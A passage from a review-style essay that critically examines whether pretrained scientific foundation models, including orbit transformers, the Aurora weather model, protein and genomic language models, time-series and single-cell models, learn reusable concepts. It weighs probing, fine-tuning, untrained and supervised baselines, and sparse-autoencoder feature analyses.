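This evidence suggests that the force was much easier to read from the pretrained network than from the coordinates. The predictions got worse as more of the network was retrained. For Jupiter, the fully fine-tuned network's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as if the sun were pushing the planet away. The frozen probe also did poorly on parts of our solar system, with a correlation of only about 0.4 for Venus and an average error of about 70% for Uranus.

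Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data. Every planet in our solar system orbits the same star, so the star's mass never varies, and they argue that training on such narrow data favors shortcuts over general physics. Fine-tuning changed the weights most in the later layers, by about 10%, and the activations there no longer resembled the original ones. Among the neurons that changed most, the highest correlation between any single neuron and the planet's speed or distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the highest correlation with mass stayed the same. They say that fine-tuning "erased" the physics, but a drop of 0.15 is much less than erasure, although single-neuron correlations may not capture everything that was lost.

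The comparison between freezing and fine-tuning is also confounded by differences in the training data. According to their table of settings, the probe learned from 10,000 trajectories, whereas the fine-tuning data came from our solar system, so the probe may have done better partly because it saw far more varied examples. They also fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.001, five times the rate Vafa and colleagues had found to work best, and a higher rate changes the weights more. Narrow data can't explain the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses.

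The frozen-probe comparison lacks an important control, an untrained network. Internò and Klindt, two of the researchers behind this reply, also co-wrote the October 2026 warning that linear probes can succeed on random features. The researchers also chose the layer by its performance on the same 50 test sets, which makes the 0.91 slightly too favourable. Even so, random features would have to do remarkably well to close the gap between 0.45 and 0.91 on orbits unlike those in training. I think the pretrained network likely encoded something close to the force.

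It is less clear whether the network encoded Newton's law. Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the probe's predictions and report that it recovered the 1/*r*² dependence. They list three of the formulas it found. Their preferred one is 0.1/*r*² plus a leftover term made of sines. The other two don't contain 1/*r*², and both describe a force that grows with distance, at least as far as Uranus. One of them is 1/(1/*r* + 1.16), which rises from 0.46 at a distance of 1 to 0.79 at a distance of 10. Over the same range, Newton's force would fall to a hundredth of its initial value. None of the three includes the planet's mass. Symbolic regression seems too unstable here to settle the question either way.

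### A supernova that fine-tuning made look easy

Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, as Internò and colleagues show with simulated exploding stars. They tested networks trained to predict how a gas changes from one moment to the next. Pretraining worked well for the outer layers of a red supergiant, and a frozen probe could read the gas's total internal energy from the best network with a correlation of 0.91. Pretraining failed for a supernova. The networks' prediction errors were at least 0.30, compared with 0.02 for the best supergiant network, and no frozen probe reached a correlation much above 0.2. The probe on the best supernova network was off by 140% on average.

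After fine-tuning to predict the energy, however, a supernova network had an average error of only 18% and a correlation of 0.71. It must have learned most of the task from the new labels, since the frozen activations contained so little to build on. Anyone who had seen only the fine-tuned result would probably have concluded that the pretrained network understood supernovae well.

Fine-tuning an untrained copy of the network in the same way would have guarded against this mistake. Vafa and colleagues used this baseline for the lily pads and Othello, so the supernova case is more a warning about fine-tuning without a baseline than an objection to their method.

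The fluid experiments also give reason for caution about frozen probes. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the total internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the whole region, and the pressure was one of the network's inputs. A linear probe on the raw inputs should therefore have been almost perfect, but its correlation was only 0.32, compared with 0.83 for the frozen network. The likely reason is that the raw-input probe had a separate weight for every point in the region and too few simulations to fit them all, while the frozen probe used the same weights everywhere. If both probes had used the same weights at every point, the frozen network's advantage might well have disappeared.

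### Encoding a force and applying it

Even if the frozen network encoded the force, extracting it took a probe fitted to known forces, so the result doesn't show that the network could apply the force itself. Neither reply changes the encoded force to see whether the predicted orbit changes to match.

Results from similar systems give some reason for caution. Liao and Cao tested several networks, including a small one for a body moving under an inverse-square force. A linear probe could read the body's energy with an R² of 0.80, but replacing the energy with another body's had no consistent effect on the predicted motion (τ = −0.02). Energy is less necessary than force for predicting the next position, so replacing the force might well have given a different result.

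Probes can recover a system's state perfectly even when the model's dynamics are completely wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) showed this with an extreme case in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They gave a model the exact state of a cart balancing a pole, then added noise to the rule it used to predict the next state. As they added more noise, the model's predictions got worse, but probes continued to recover the state perfectly (R² of 1).

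The failure of fine-tuning is no more conclusive. It may have failed because the network didn't represent force, because the labels were too few or too similar, or because the training settings were bad. It does show that this way of reusing the network didn't work, which matters to anyone planning to fine-tune it on a handful of labels. To separate the explanations, one could use the same labelled orbits to fit a probe on the frozen network and to fine-tune the whole network, then repeat both with an untrained copy.

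In November 2026, Christou, Kar and colleagues came closer to this in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, although they were mainly trying to improve forecasts. They trained new orbit transformers, also with about 109 million parameters, on 100,000 trajectories. They then fine-tuned them on 25 force labels for each of 16 orbits and measured the cosine between the predicted and true force directions, which is 1 when they always match.

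A plain transformer like the original averaged 0.34. A network that predicted each planet's movement relative to its star, and had also been trained to predict how its own activations would change over time, averaged 0.54. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that design matters, though each network was trained only once. Adding force labels to the plain transformer's pretraining did not help it learn forces afterwards (0.28).

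They also fitted linear probes for the acceleration to four of their frozen networks, all of which predicted relative movement. The probes failed, with a squared error about 99% of what one would get by always predicting zero and a cosine of about 0.2. This doesn't refute Internò and colleagues, whose network was trained on a hundred times as many orbits. But the four networks forecast orbits reasonably well, so accurate forecasts don't guarantee that a linear probe can recover the force.

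Even a moderate cosine can be misleading. On one elongated orbit, transformers trained on force labels scored 0.37. Replacing all their predictions with the average prediction, a single fixed arrow, raised the score to 0.39. A planet on such an orbit spends most of its time on the far side, where it moves slowly, so the force usually points in roughly the same direction. If the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of its elongation, is *e*, the best fixed arrow has an average cosine of exactly *e*, which is 0.45 here. A network can therefore outscore these transformers without using the planet's position.

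## Do the representations help with new tasks more than simple alternatives do?

The fixed arrow that outscored the orbit transformers was a very simple alternative to a large network. Reusing a network for a new task makes sense only if it beats the alternatives available for that task. To test this, researchers need labelled examples of the new task and several other methods trained on the same examples.

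### Learning curves and their baselines

The pretrained network can compete in two forms, either frozen, with a small model on top, or fine-tuned. It should face at least three rivals that had no pretraining:

- the same architecture trained from scratch, which shows how far the new labels alone can take it
- the same small model on the activations of an untrained copy, a baseline that also serves as a control for probes
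- a simple supervised model suited to the task, which is what a sensible person would otherwise use

The ranking can change with the number of labels, so one comparison isn't enough. Here are some invented accuracies for a new task.

| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels | 5,000 labels | 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, frozen | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pretrained network, fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
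| Same network from scratch | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Untrained network, frozen | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Simple supervised model | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

With 50 labels, the best method that uses pretraining is 9 points ahead of the best one that doesn't. The lead shrinks to 5 points with 500 labels and 3 with 5,000, and disappears with 50,000. A researcher who tested only with 50,000 labels would conclude that pretraining was useless, while one who tested only with 50, and compared the frozen network only with the one trained from scratch, would report a gain of 18 points, twice the real advantage.

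The frozen network's curve flattens early because the small model can only use what the representation already contains. Fine-tuning removes that limit, but with few labels it can damage the representation, as it may have done in the orbit experiments.

The table can also be used to estimate how many labels pretraining saves. The frozen network reaches 0.78 with 500 labels. If the simple model's accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of labels, it needs about 1,600 to match that. Saving about 1,100 labels matters more when each one takes a week of laboratory work than when it takes a mouse click.

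### Reading the water cycle from a weather model

Aurora is a 1.3-billion-parameter weather model that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead. Its developers pretrained it on temperature, humidity, wind and pressure, but not on rain or the state of the soil. In *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such variables with Aurora without changing its weights.

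Aurora divides the map into patches of 4 × 4 grid points and computes activations for each patch. For each new variable, the researchers trained a small MLP decoder, with about 300,000 parameters, to turn a patch's activations into one value per grid point. They trained the decoders on 17,000 moments between 2002 and 2014 and tested them on 2020. For comparison, they also fine-tuned all of Aurora, adding the new variables to both its inputs and outputs. The scores are correlations with the reference data.

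| Variable | Decoder on frozen Aurora | Aurora fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Potential evaporation | 0.958 | 0.992 |
| Precipitation | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Runoff | 0.420 | 0.559 |

Other decoders predicted eight flows of energy, such as the heat rising from the ground and the sunlight reaching it. In forecasts of up to 16 days, their errors for heat and thermal radiation were close to those of ACE2, a model trained on these quantities. They did worse on sunlight at the surface, which is zero over half the globe at any moment and so is unlike anything in Aurora's training data. Another decoder failed to predict terrestrial water storage, which includes groundwater.

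Lehmann and colleagues conclude that a decoder works well if the new variable is closely related to the variables Aurora already predicts. Potential evaporation depends mostly on wind, air temperature and pressure, all of which Aurora predicts. Rain often falls where winds bring moist air together, so wind and humidity contain a good deal of information about it. Runoff depends more on conditions on the ground. In the basin of the Ob, a Siberian river, it comes largely from melting snow, which the decoder couldn't predict but the fine-tuned network could.

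This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how strongly each new variable is related to the old ones, and soil moisture doesn't fit it well. Soil moisture depends on processes in the ground that Aurora leaves out, yet its decoder had the highest correlation of the four. Geography may explain this. Deserts are dry and rainforests are wet all year round, and Aurora's inputs include the soil type, so a decoder could score well by identifying the place. A table of each place's usual soil moisture for the time of year would have been a good baseline. The fine-tuned network's 0.999 is not a fair standard either. That network receives the current soil moisture as an input, and soil moisture changes very little in six hours, so it could almost copy the input.

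In the study, Aurora's decoders trained twice as fast as the full network and needed about a third less memory. But the researchers did not train a decoder on an untrained copy of Aurora, or a small network directly on temperature, humidity and wind. Without these baselines, we can't tell how much the pretrained representation contributed. Labels were also plentiful, since each of the 17,000 training maps covers about a million grid points, so we learn little about how well the decoders would work with few labels.

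How the decoder compares with other weather models depends heavily on the reference data. It matched FuXi, a specialised forecasting model, with a correlation of 0.71 when both were measured against the rainfall dataset the decoder was trained on. Against ERA5, the standard reconstruction of past weather, the decoder scored 0.622 and FuXi scored 0.928.

### Which features of a protein network are reusable?

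In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) published 370 experiments that included the baselines missing from the Aurora study. They examined protein language models, which learn by filling in hidden amino acids in the chains that make up proteins. They fed each layer's frozen activations to a linear model and tested it on ten tasks.

In one unusual baseline, they shuffled a network's pretrained weights at random, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. If the shuffled network had matched the original, pretraining would have helped only by setting the weights to a sensible scale. The table gives results for the last layer of ESM-1b, a transformer with 650 million parameters. The first two rows are accuracies and the others are rank correlations.

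| Task | Training proteins | Raw sequence | Untrained | Shuffled | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure | 8,678 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Location in the cell | 9,503 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Melting temperature | 22,335 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| GB1 binding, random split | 6,289 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| AAV viability, from single mutants | 1,053 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
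| GB1 binding, from single and double mutants | 381 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Secondary structure means whether each amino acid sits in a helix, a strand or a loose coil. GB1 is a protein fragment of 56 amino acids, and its variants have mutations at up to four positions. AAV is a virus, and its variants have mutations in its shell. In the last two rows, the linear model had to predict the effects of mutations in variants with more mutations than any in its training data.

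Pretraining helped most clearly with predicting secondary structure, where accuracy kept rising with deeper layers, larger networks and longer pretraining. What a network learns as it gets better at filling in amino acids therefore also helps with structure. For five other tasks, including location and melting temperature, pretraining beat the baselines, but most of the gain came in the first three to five layers, even in networks with more than 30. On melting temperature, a network with 600,000 parameters scored 0.45, compared with 0.58 for one a thousand times larger. Li and colleagues conclude that these tasks depend on simple features that a network learns early, and that scaling up the same kind of pretraining may not improve results on them.

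Larger pretrained networks did better on three of the five tasks, but on two of those three, untrained networks also improved with size by a similar proportion, so the gains there may not come from pretraining.

On the last two tasks in the table, pretraining gave no reliable advantage over untrained networks, even though these tasks had the fewest training examples of the ten. Scarce labels therefore do not guarantee that pretraining will help. The representation must also contain information that distinguishes the new examples from one another.

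The study may understate what the networks can do. For every task except secondary structure, the researchers averaged the activations over the whole protein, which can hide the effect of a few mutations. Fine-tuning also scored higher on some tasks. On one AAV task, a fine-tuned network scored 0.81, while the linear model on the same network's frozen activations scored 0.68.

Later work supports the doubts about size. In *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025) found that larger models do not necessarily outperform smaller ones when reused for new tasks. Their comparison included models far larger than ESM-1b, one of them with 15 billion parameters.

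### Well-tuned models without pretraining

An untrained copy is often a weak competitor, because nobody would choose it for serious work. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*. Their automatic procedure, DASHA, starts from a standard convolutional network, which slides small filters along the data. DASHA chooses the width and spacing of the filters, tunes the training settings, and trains the network on the target task alone. They ran it on 18 genomics tasks, such as recognising stretches of DNA that control genes.

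| Model | Parameters | Base pairs of DNA in pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASHA | up to 10.5 million | none | 0.761 |
| Caduceus-PH | 1.9 million | 35 billion | 0.725 |
| NT-Multispecies | 500 million | 174 billion | 0.700 |
| Wide ResNet (no DASHA search) | 2.0 million | none | 0.694 |
| NT-1000G | 2.5 billion | 20.5 trillion | 0.656 |

Tuning made a large difference. The ordinary Wide ResNet, one of DASHA's two starting points, would have performed worse than several pretrained models, and a researcher who used it as the only baseline would have reported that pretraining had succeeded. DASHA's margin also depends on how one combines results across tasks. Its average rank was 3.69, barely ahead of NT-Multispecies at 3.81.

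In time-series forecasting, Xu and colleagues revived linear autoregression, a method about a century old that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. In an earlier evaluation, a similar method could use at most the five previous steps. When Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512, autoregression matched or beat every openly available foundation model on a standard set of forecasting tasks. In satellite imaging, tuned convolutional networks matched the latest foundation models at classification. The researchers say that these fields have not yet had their "BERT moment", referring to the language model whose results led researchers to fine-tune by default.

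However, the two sides were not tuned equally. DASHA searched for a new design on every task, while the genomics scores for the foundation models came from earlier publications, and the researchers assumed that the developers had tuned those models well. The experiments also used all the labels available for each task. According to the review *Evolving computational paradigms for noncoding variant pathogenicity prediction*, genomic foundation models are particularly attractive when labels are limited, so a pretrained model that lost every comparison in the table could still be the best choice for someone with 50 labels.

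### Is DNA too weak a training signal?

*Genomic Foundationless Models* (2026) compares seven genomic models with untrained copies on 52 tasks. Pretraining brought modest gains that depended on how each model divides DNA into tokens. Models that read one letter at a time often matched or beat larger pretrained models that read chunks of several letters, though some of the models that read chunks seemed to benefit from pretraining.

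The tokenizer may explain this. Changing one letter turns a chunk into a different token, and in an untrained network the two tokens' vectors are unrelated. Pretraining can teach the network that the chunks are similar, but a network that takes single letters as input has that information from the start. Some of the benefit of pretraining may therefore come from recovering similarities that the tokenizer hid.

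In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) propose a more basic explanation, that DNA is too unpredictable for a network to learn much from it. They trained five networks on English text and ten on plant DNA, all with the same architecture, 90 million parameters and 4,096 possible tokens. Five of the DNA networks read chunks of six letters, and the other five read chunks of varying length. All fifteen networks learned by predicting hidden tokens.

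The researchers measured how far each network's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely. In bits, this distance is

*D* = log<sub>2</sub> 4096 − *H* = 12 − *H*,

where *H* is the uncertainty (entropy) of the prediction. *D* averaged more than 10 bits for text, about 3 for DNA in chunks of varying length, and less than 1 for DNA in chunks of six. So the text networks were typically about as uncertain as someone choosing among fewer than four tokens, and the six-letter networks as someone choosing among more than 2,000.

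Networks that differed only in their random starting weights also represented tokens less consistently when trained on DNA than when trained on text. For each token, the researchers found the token with the most similar vector in each network. This was the same token in two text networks 75% of the time, but in two DNA networks only 42% or 37% of the time, depending on the tokenizer.

They then calculated each weight's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probability of the right token is to a small change in that weight. In the text networks, most of the Fisher information was in the transformer layers, which combine information from different positions. In the DNA networks, most was in the embedding layers, which turn each token into a vector without using its neighbours. Rochkoulets and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the DNA networks hardly use the relationships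 between tokens.

If so, that would explain why such networks help little with new tasks. But the experiment included no new tasks, so the link to poor transfer is still a hypothesis. An average over whole genomes may also hide useful structure. *Seven points on the current state of AI in genomics* (Blekhman, 2026) repeats the observation that the functional parts of DNA are sparse and separated by long repetitive stretches. A network could learn something valuable about those parts and still make uncertain predictions almost everywhere else.

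There is also evidence that networks learn something from DNA alone, because their scores depend on which genomes they were pretrained on. In the benchmark *GENEB* (2026), nearly all the task categories concern eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. A model pretrained on microbes scored 0.427 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while two models of matched design pretrained on many eukaryotes scored 0.512. Evo-1-131K, with 7 billion parameters, was among the weakest on several kinds of task, probably because it had also trained on the wrong organisms.

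Pretraining also works better when it uses more than the DNA sequence alone. In *Pretraining Improves Prediction of Genomic Datasets Across Species*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) pretrained networks to predict laboratory measurements on human DNA, such as how active each gene is. After fine-tuning on other tissues and species, these networks were significantly more accurate than networks trained from scratch and took less time to train. However, pretraining on too many tasks made the networks worse, and fine-tuning only partly fixed this.

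A recent review, *Transformer models in genomics*, instead credits models pretrained on sequence alone with wider transfer, and models pretrained on measurements with better results on their own target. But it notes that researchers almost never evaluate the two groups on the same tasks, so neither approach has clearly won.

### Time-series models and their untrained copies

In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) compared seven pretrained models with untrained copies of themselves. The task was to classify examples from a public archive of 30 datasets, where each example is a set of simultaneous measurements over time. They froze every network, trained four kinds of classifier on its activations, and averaged the results. For the untrained copies, they also averaged over five sets of random weights.

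Pretraining raised accuracy by 2.58 percentage points on average. Across 183 pairings of a model with a dataset, the pretrained version was more accurate than its untrained copy in 127, equally accurate in 3 and less accurate in 53. The average gains for the seven models ranged from 1.43 to 5.19 points. After a correction for running seven tests, only the gain for a model called NuTime was statistically significant. The other gains may still be real, because each test used only 26 or 27 datasets. One of those models was more accurate than its untrained copy on 21 of 26 datasets, and its gain narrowly missed significance.

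Pretraining helped substantially on some datasets and hurt substantially on others, which the averages don't show. It raised MOMENT-Small's accuracy from 0.525 to 0.740 on a dataset of worm movements, but lowered it from 0.488 to 0.270 on recordings of brain activity during hand movements. Anyone considering such a model should therefore run the comparison on their own data.

A model can gain a lot from pretraining and still perform poorly. NuTime gained the most of the seven models because its untrained copy was very weak, but its accuracy after pretraining was still the lowest, at 0.626. An untrained copy of another model, Mantis, scored 0.702 on nearly the same datasets.

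Three methods designed for time series, none of them pretrained, had higher average accuracy than all seven foundation models. On the 24 datasets that every method completed, ROCKET scored 0.754, and the best foundation model, Mantis, scored 0.731. ROCKET applies randomly chosen filters to the data and trains a classifier on the results. The comparison is a little unfair to the foundation models because their scores are averages over four classifiers, whereas a user would pick the best one. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim also did not test fine-tuning, which might have improved the foundation models' scores.

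### Why a readable concept may not help

A probe for the band gap is a small transfer test, because the band gap is what the materials scientist wants to know. Probing and transfer tests can give different results only when the probed concept differs from the new task.

In the protein experiments, a protein's secondary structure was much easier to read from ESM-1b than from an untrained copy (0.82 versus 0.45). Yet after training on single and double mutants, the same network was no better than its untrained copy at predicting how strongly GB1 variants bind. The variants all differ from the same short protein by at most four changes, so most of them probably have nearly the same helices and strands. Knowing where these are can't help much in ranking the variants.

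A concept can also be relevant to a task and still account for little of it. Suppose that a river's flow *T* depends on rainfall *r* and snowmelt *s*, which are uncorrelated and vary equally:

*T* = *r* + 3*s*.

The variance of *T* is then 1 + 9 = 10 times that of *r*. If a network represents rainfall perfectly but contains no information about snowmelt, the best possible prediction of the flow has an R² of 1/10. Aurora's decoder may have had a similar problem in the Ob basin.

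The number of labels matters too. A probe trained on 100,000 examples can find a concept that barely affects the activations, but a scientist with only 50 examples may not be able to separate that concept from everything else the network encodes.

Conversely, a network can help with a new task without containing any sophisticated concept, because the task may need only simple features. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, studied this with images of two digits side by side. They trained a network to recognise the left digit, then reused it to recognise the right one, controlling how often particular digits appeared together. The stronger this correlation was, the better the reused network did when they retrained only its output layer.

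Even with no correlation, Bob did better than the 10% he would get by guessing, although information about the right digit could not have helped Alice. Mohamud and Brink explain that Alice's network started from random weights, and training never fully removed its response to the right half of the image. Bob was benefiting from random features, and comparing her network with an untrained one would have shown how much. When the two tasks had little in common, he did best by keeping only the lower layers and retraining the rest, which fits the finding that many protein tasks gain little from the deeper layers.

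Even for a single task, the layer that predicts best on its own may not be the most useful one. Cho, Kim and Kim, in *Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*, tested two genomic models on 8,008 single-letter mutations from ClinVar, a database of genetic variants and their medical effects. They measured how far each mutation shifts a layer's activations and how well that shift alone classifies the mutations. They also trained a classifier on all the layers together. In both models, this combined classifier depended most on a different layer from the one with the best individual score.

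## What have researchers found inside scientific models already called foundation models?

Scientists can call a model a "foundation model" without knowing what it has learned about their field, so researchers in several fields have begun to look inside such models. They rarely know in advance which concepts to look for, so most train a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, and compare its features with what scientists already know.

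### An atlas of two single-cell models

The cells of a body have nearly the same genes but use them to different degrees. Single-cell sequencing measures each gene's expression, or how active it is, in individual cells. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on these measurements from about 30 million and 33 million cells, respectively. Geneformer receives a cell's genes in order of expression, while scGPT receives the expression values themselves. Both learn by predicting part of a cell's measurements from the rest.

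Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a separate autoencoder on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and scGPT's 12. Each autoencoder had four times as many features as its layer had activations, and only 32 could be active for any one gene in a cell. The autoencoders produced 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT, excluding those that never became active.

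To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and checked whether they overlapped with a known group of genes more than chance would explain. The groups came from five databases, which cover biological processes, pathways, interacting proteins and genes under common control. In Geneformer, 52.4% of features matched at least one group, compared with 31.0% in scGPT. One feature in Geneformer's first layer responds most to CDK1, CDC20 and other genes involved in cell division. Other features match DNA repair or the activation of immune cells. Matches to interacting proteins were rarer, with 248 to 302 in each of the first five layers.

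A match can depend on only a few genes, which makes it weaker evidence than it sounds. If a pathway contains 100 of 20,000 genes, a random set of 20 genes would include four or more of them only about three times in a million. Four genes would therefore be enough for a match, even after correcting for 10,000 tests, and the other 16 might have nothing to do with the pathway. The atlas also includes no untrained copy of either network, so it is unclear how many of the matches depend on training.

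Kendiukhov used autoencoders to extract at least 82,525 features from Geneformer's 18 layers, each of which has its own 1,152 activations. Within a layer, that is about four features per activation, a ratio set by the size Kendiukhov chose for the autoencoders. Kendiukhov describes the features as concepts represented in 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70, but this divides the features from all 18 layers by the dimensions of one.

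Some evidence suggests that Geneformer uses the features. Kendiukhov set 50 well-labelled ones to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in the network's output. For the median feature, the output changed 2.36 times as much for genes in the matching group as for other genes. Part of this difference is built into the test, because a feature is most active on the genes used to label it, and removing it directly changes only the activations where it was active. The same test on scGPT gave a ratio of 0.98, but Kendiukhov had to replace every expression value with 1 because the originals were unavailable.

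### Genes that vary together and genes that control each other

Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If a network had learned which factors control which genes, a scientist could use it to predict what happens when a drug blocks one of those factors.

To test for this knowledge, Kendiukhov used an existing experiment in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time. The test covered 100 genes, 48 of them transcription factors with known targets. For each gene, Kendiukhov ran 20 treated cells through Geneformer and looked for features that activated differently than in untreated cells. A transcription factor passed if the features that changed matched its known targets.

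Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases, so Geneformer's activations do reflect the disturbance. But only 3 of the 48 factors (6.2%) passed, and Kendiukhov had set 30% as the threshold for success. The autoencoders had been trained on a single line of laboratory cells, which might have been too uniform, so Kendiukhov trained new ones on immune, kidney and lung cells as well. With these, 5 of the 48 factors passed. None of the five had passed the first time, so luck may explain most of the passes.

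Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation comes from Geneformer, not the autoencoders. That is plausible, but the test may also be too weak. On average, only 2.5 features responded when a gene was suppressed, and the database of known targets is incomplete. Running the same test directly on the expression values would show whether 20 cells are enough to reveal a factor's targets.

There is also a general reason to expect such a network to fail. Take three invented genes, A, B and C, that could be connected in either of two ways:

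| | A controls B and C | B controls A, and A controls C |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | B = A + noise; C = A + noise | A = 0.8 × B + noise; C = A + noise |
| Correlation of A with B, and of A with C | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Correlation of B with C | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Effect of lowering B by 1 | A and C stay the same | A and C both fall by 0.8 |

If the expression levels are normally distributed and the noise has the right variance, the two arrangements produce exactly the same distribution of cells. (In the first, A has variance 1 and both noise terms have variance 0.25. In the second, B has variance 1.25 and the noise terms have variances 0.2 and 0.25.) A network that learns to predict genes from one another in undisturbed cells cannot distinguish the two, however many cells it is trained on. It could learn the difference from experiments that change B, and Kendiukhov suggests including such experiments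 in pretraining.

A companion study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about the two networks' attention. It tested whether the attention between two genes helps predict which genes respond when another is suppressed. Adding attention to measures that describe each gene on its own changed the AUROC by less than 0.001 in every comparison. Adding the correlation between the genes did not help either. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* reports a more positive result. It averages each gene's activations over many cells, so information about regulation may be present in a form that the other two analyses miss.

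### Features in protein language models

Protein databases record the function of individual stretches of a protein, so researchers can check features more precisely in protein models than in single-cell models. The results also matter in practice because many tools for predicting the effects of genetic variants rely on representations learned by language models of proteins or DNA. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) lists 61 such tools among the 174 it reviews.

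Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained autoencoders with about 10,000 features on each layer of a small version of ESM-2, a protein language model. They compared the features with 433 concepts from the database Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites and zinc fingers. Their score combines precision *P*, the share of a feature's activations that fall inside the annotated region, with recall *R*, the share of the region that the feature finds:

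F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

One feature activates on two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1, but its recall is only 0.011 when counted by amino acids, which gives an F1 of 0.02. Simon and Zou thought this score unfair to a feature that finds every such domain, so they counted recall by domains instead, which raises both recall and F1 to 1.

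With a threshold of 0.5 on this score, up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the layer's 320 original neurons. That is about 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons, so much of the difference comes from the larger number of features. But the features also covered far more concepts, 143 compared with 15. When Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights, hundreds of features still detected single types of amino acid, but none matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned.

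Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, studied a larger version of ESM-2. For each of 270 known motifs, short patterns with a particular function, they took the feature with the highest AUROC out of 40,960. The median AUROC was 0.80 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.88 for one they had trained to activate its features on neighbouring amino acids together.

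This scoring method favours different features from Simon and Zou's. If a feature is never active outside a motif and is active on a share *p* of the amino acids inside it, its AUROC is 0.5 + *p*/2, so it must cover 80% of the motif to reach 0.9. The recombinase feature, with its perfect F1, would score 0.51. Encouraging neighbours to activate together therefore helps raise AUROC. False alarms, however, lower AUROC only slightly. A feature that is active on all 20 amino acids of a motif and on 1% of 10,000 others scores 0.995, although only 20 of its 120 activations are correct. One of Hou and colleagues' features matched 17 motifs found at the end of the protein chain, but it was also active in 39% of randomly chosen proteins.

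Most features remain unexplained by either measure. *RumiFold* (2026) uses a longer list of concepts and a stricter rule. A feature gets a label only if it predicts the concept on new proteins better than an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

| Study | Network | Concepts | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 433 | under 20% across layers |
| Hou and colleagues | ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 270 short motifs | 0.4% (AUROC above 0.9) |
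| *RumiFold* | ESM-C | 9,276 | 21.3% |
| *RumiFold* | untrained autoencoder | 9,276 | 1.1% |

Hou and colleagues' figure is so low partly because they compared the features only with short motifs. They also found 106 features that matched larger structural domains.

Some of the unmatched features may represent biology that no database lists yet, and others may be artefacts of the autoencoder. Describing a feature in words does not show which kind it is. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder for which the language model GPT-5 had written biological descriptions of all 16,384 features. Such descriptions need testing because a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything. Simon and Zou tested Claude's descriptions of 1,200 features by checking whether they could be used to predict how strongly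 each feature activates on a protein. According to *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, working out what a feature means physically still depends heavily on experts.

Unlabeled features can also be useful. To predict how mutations affect a protein's stability, Hou and colleagues kept ESM-2 and the autoencoder fixed and used laboratory measurements only to select features. With 1,404 of the 40,960 features, the median correlation with measured stability on new proteins was 0.61, while ESM-2 itself reached 0.43 across the whole dataset. In *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, the features had labels, and mutations that silenced them at more positions tended to damage the protein's function more, even though the researchers had not trained on any measurements of damage.

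*RumiFold* reports that most of its labelled features detect a particular protein family or domain. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mainly store which amino acids evolved together, rather than the physics of folding. The single-cell models are similar in this respect. Patterns of evolution are very informative about natural proteins, but they may be a poor guide to a designed protein that belongs to no known family.

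### Fluids and network traffic

Physicists have equations for fluids, so they can say much more exactly what a model ought to contain. Walrus is a foundation model that predicts how fluids and other continuous materials move. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, trained an autoencoder on one of Walrus's layers and obtained more than 20,000 features. They used enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling, to choose which features to examine. They then compared simulations of shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other.

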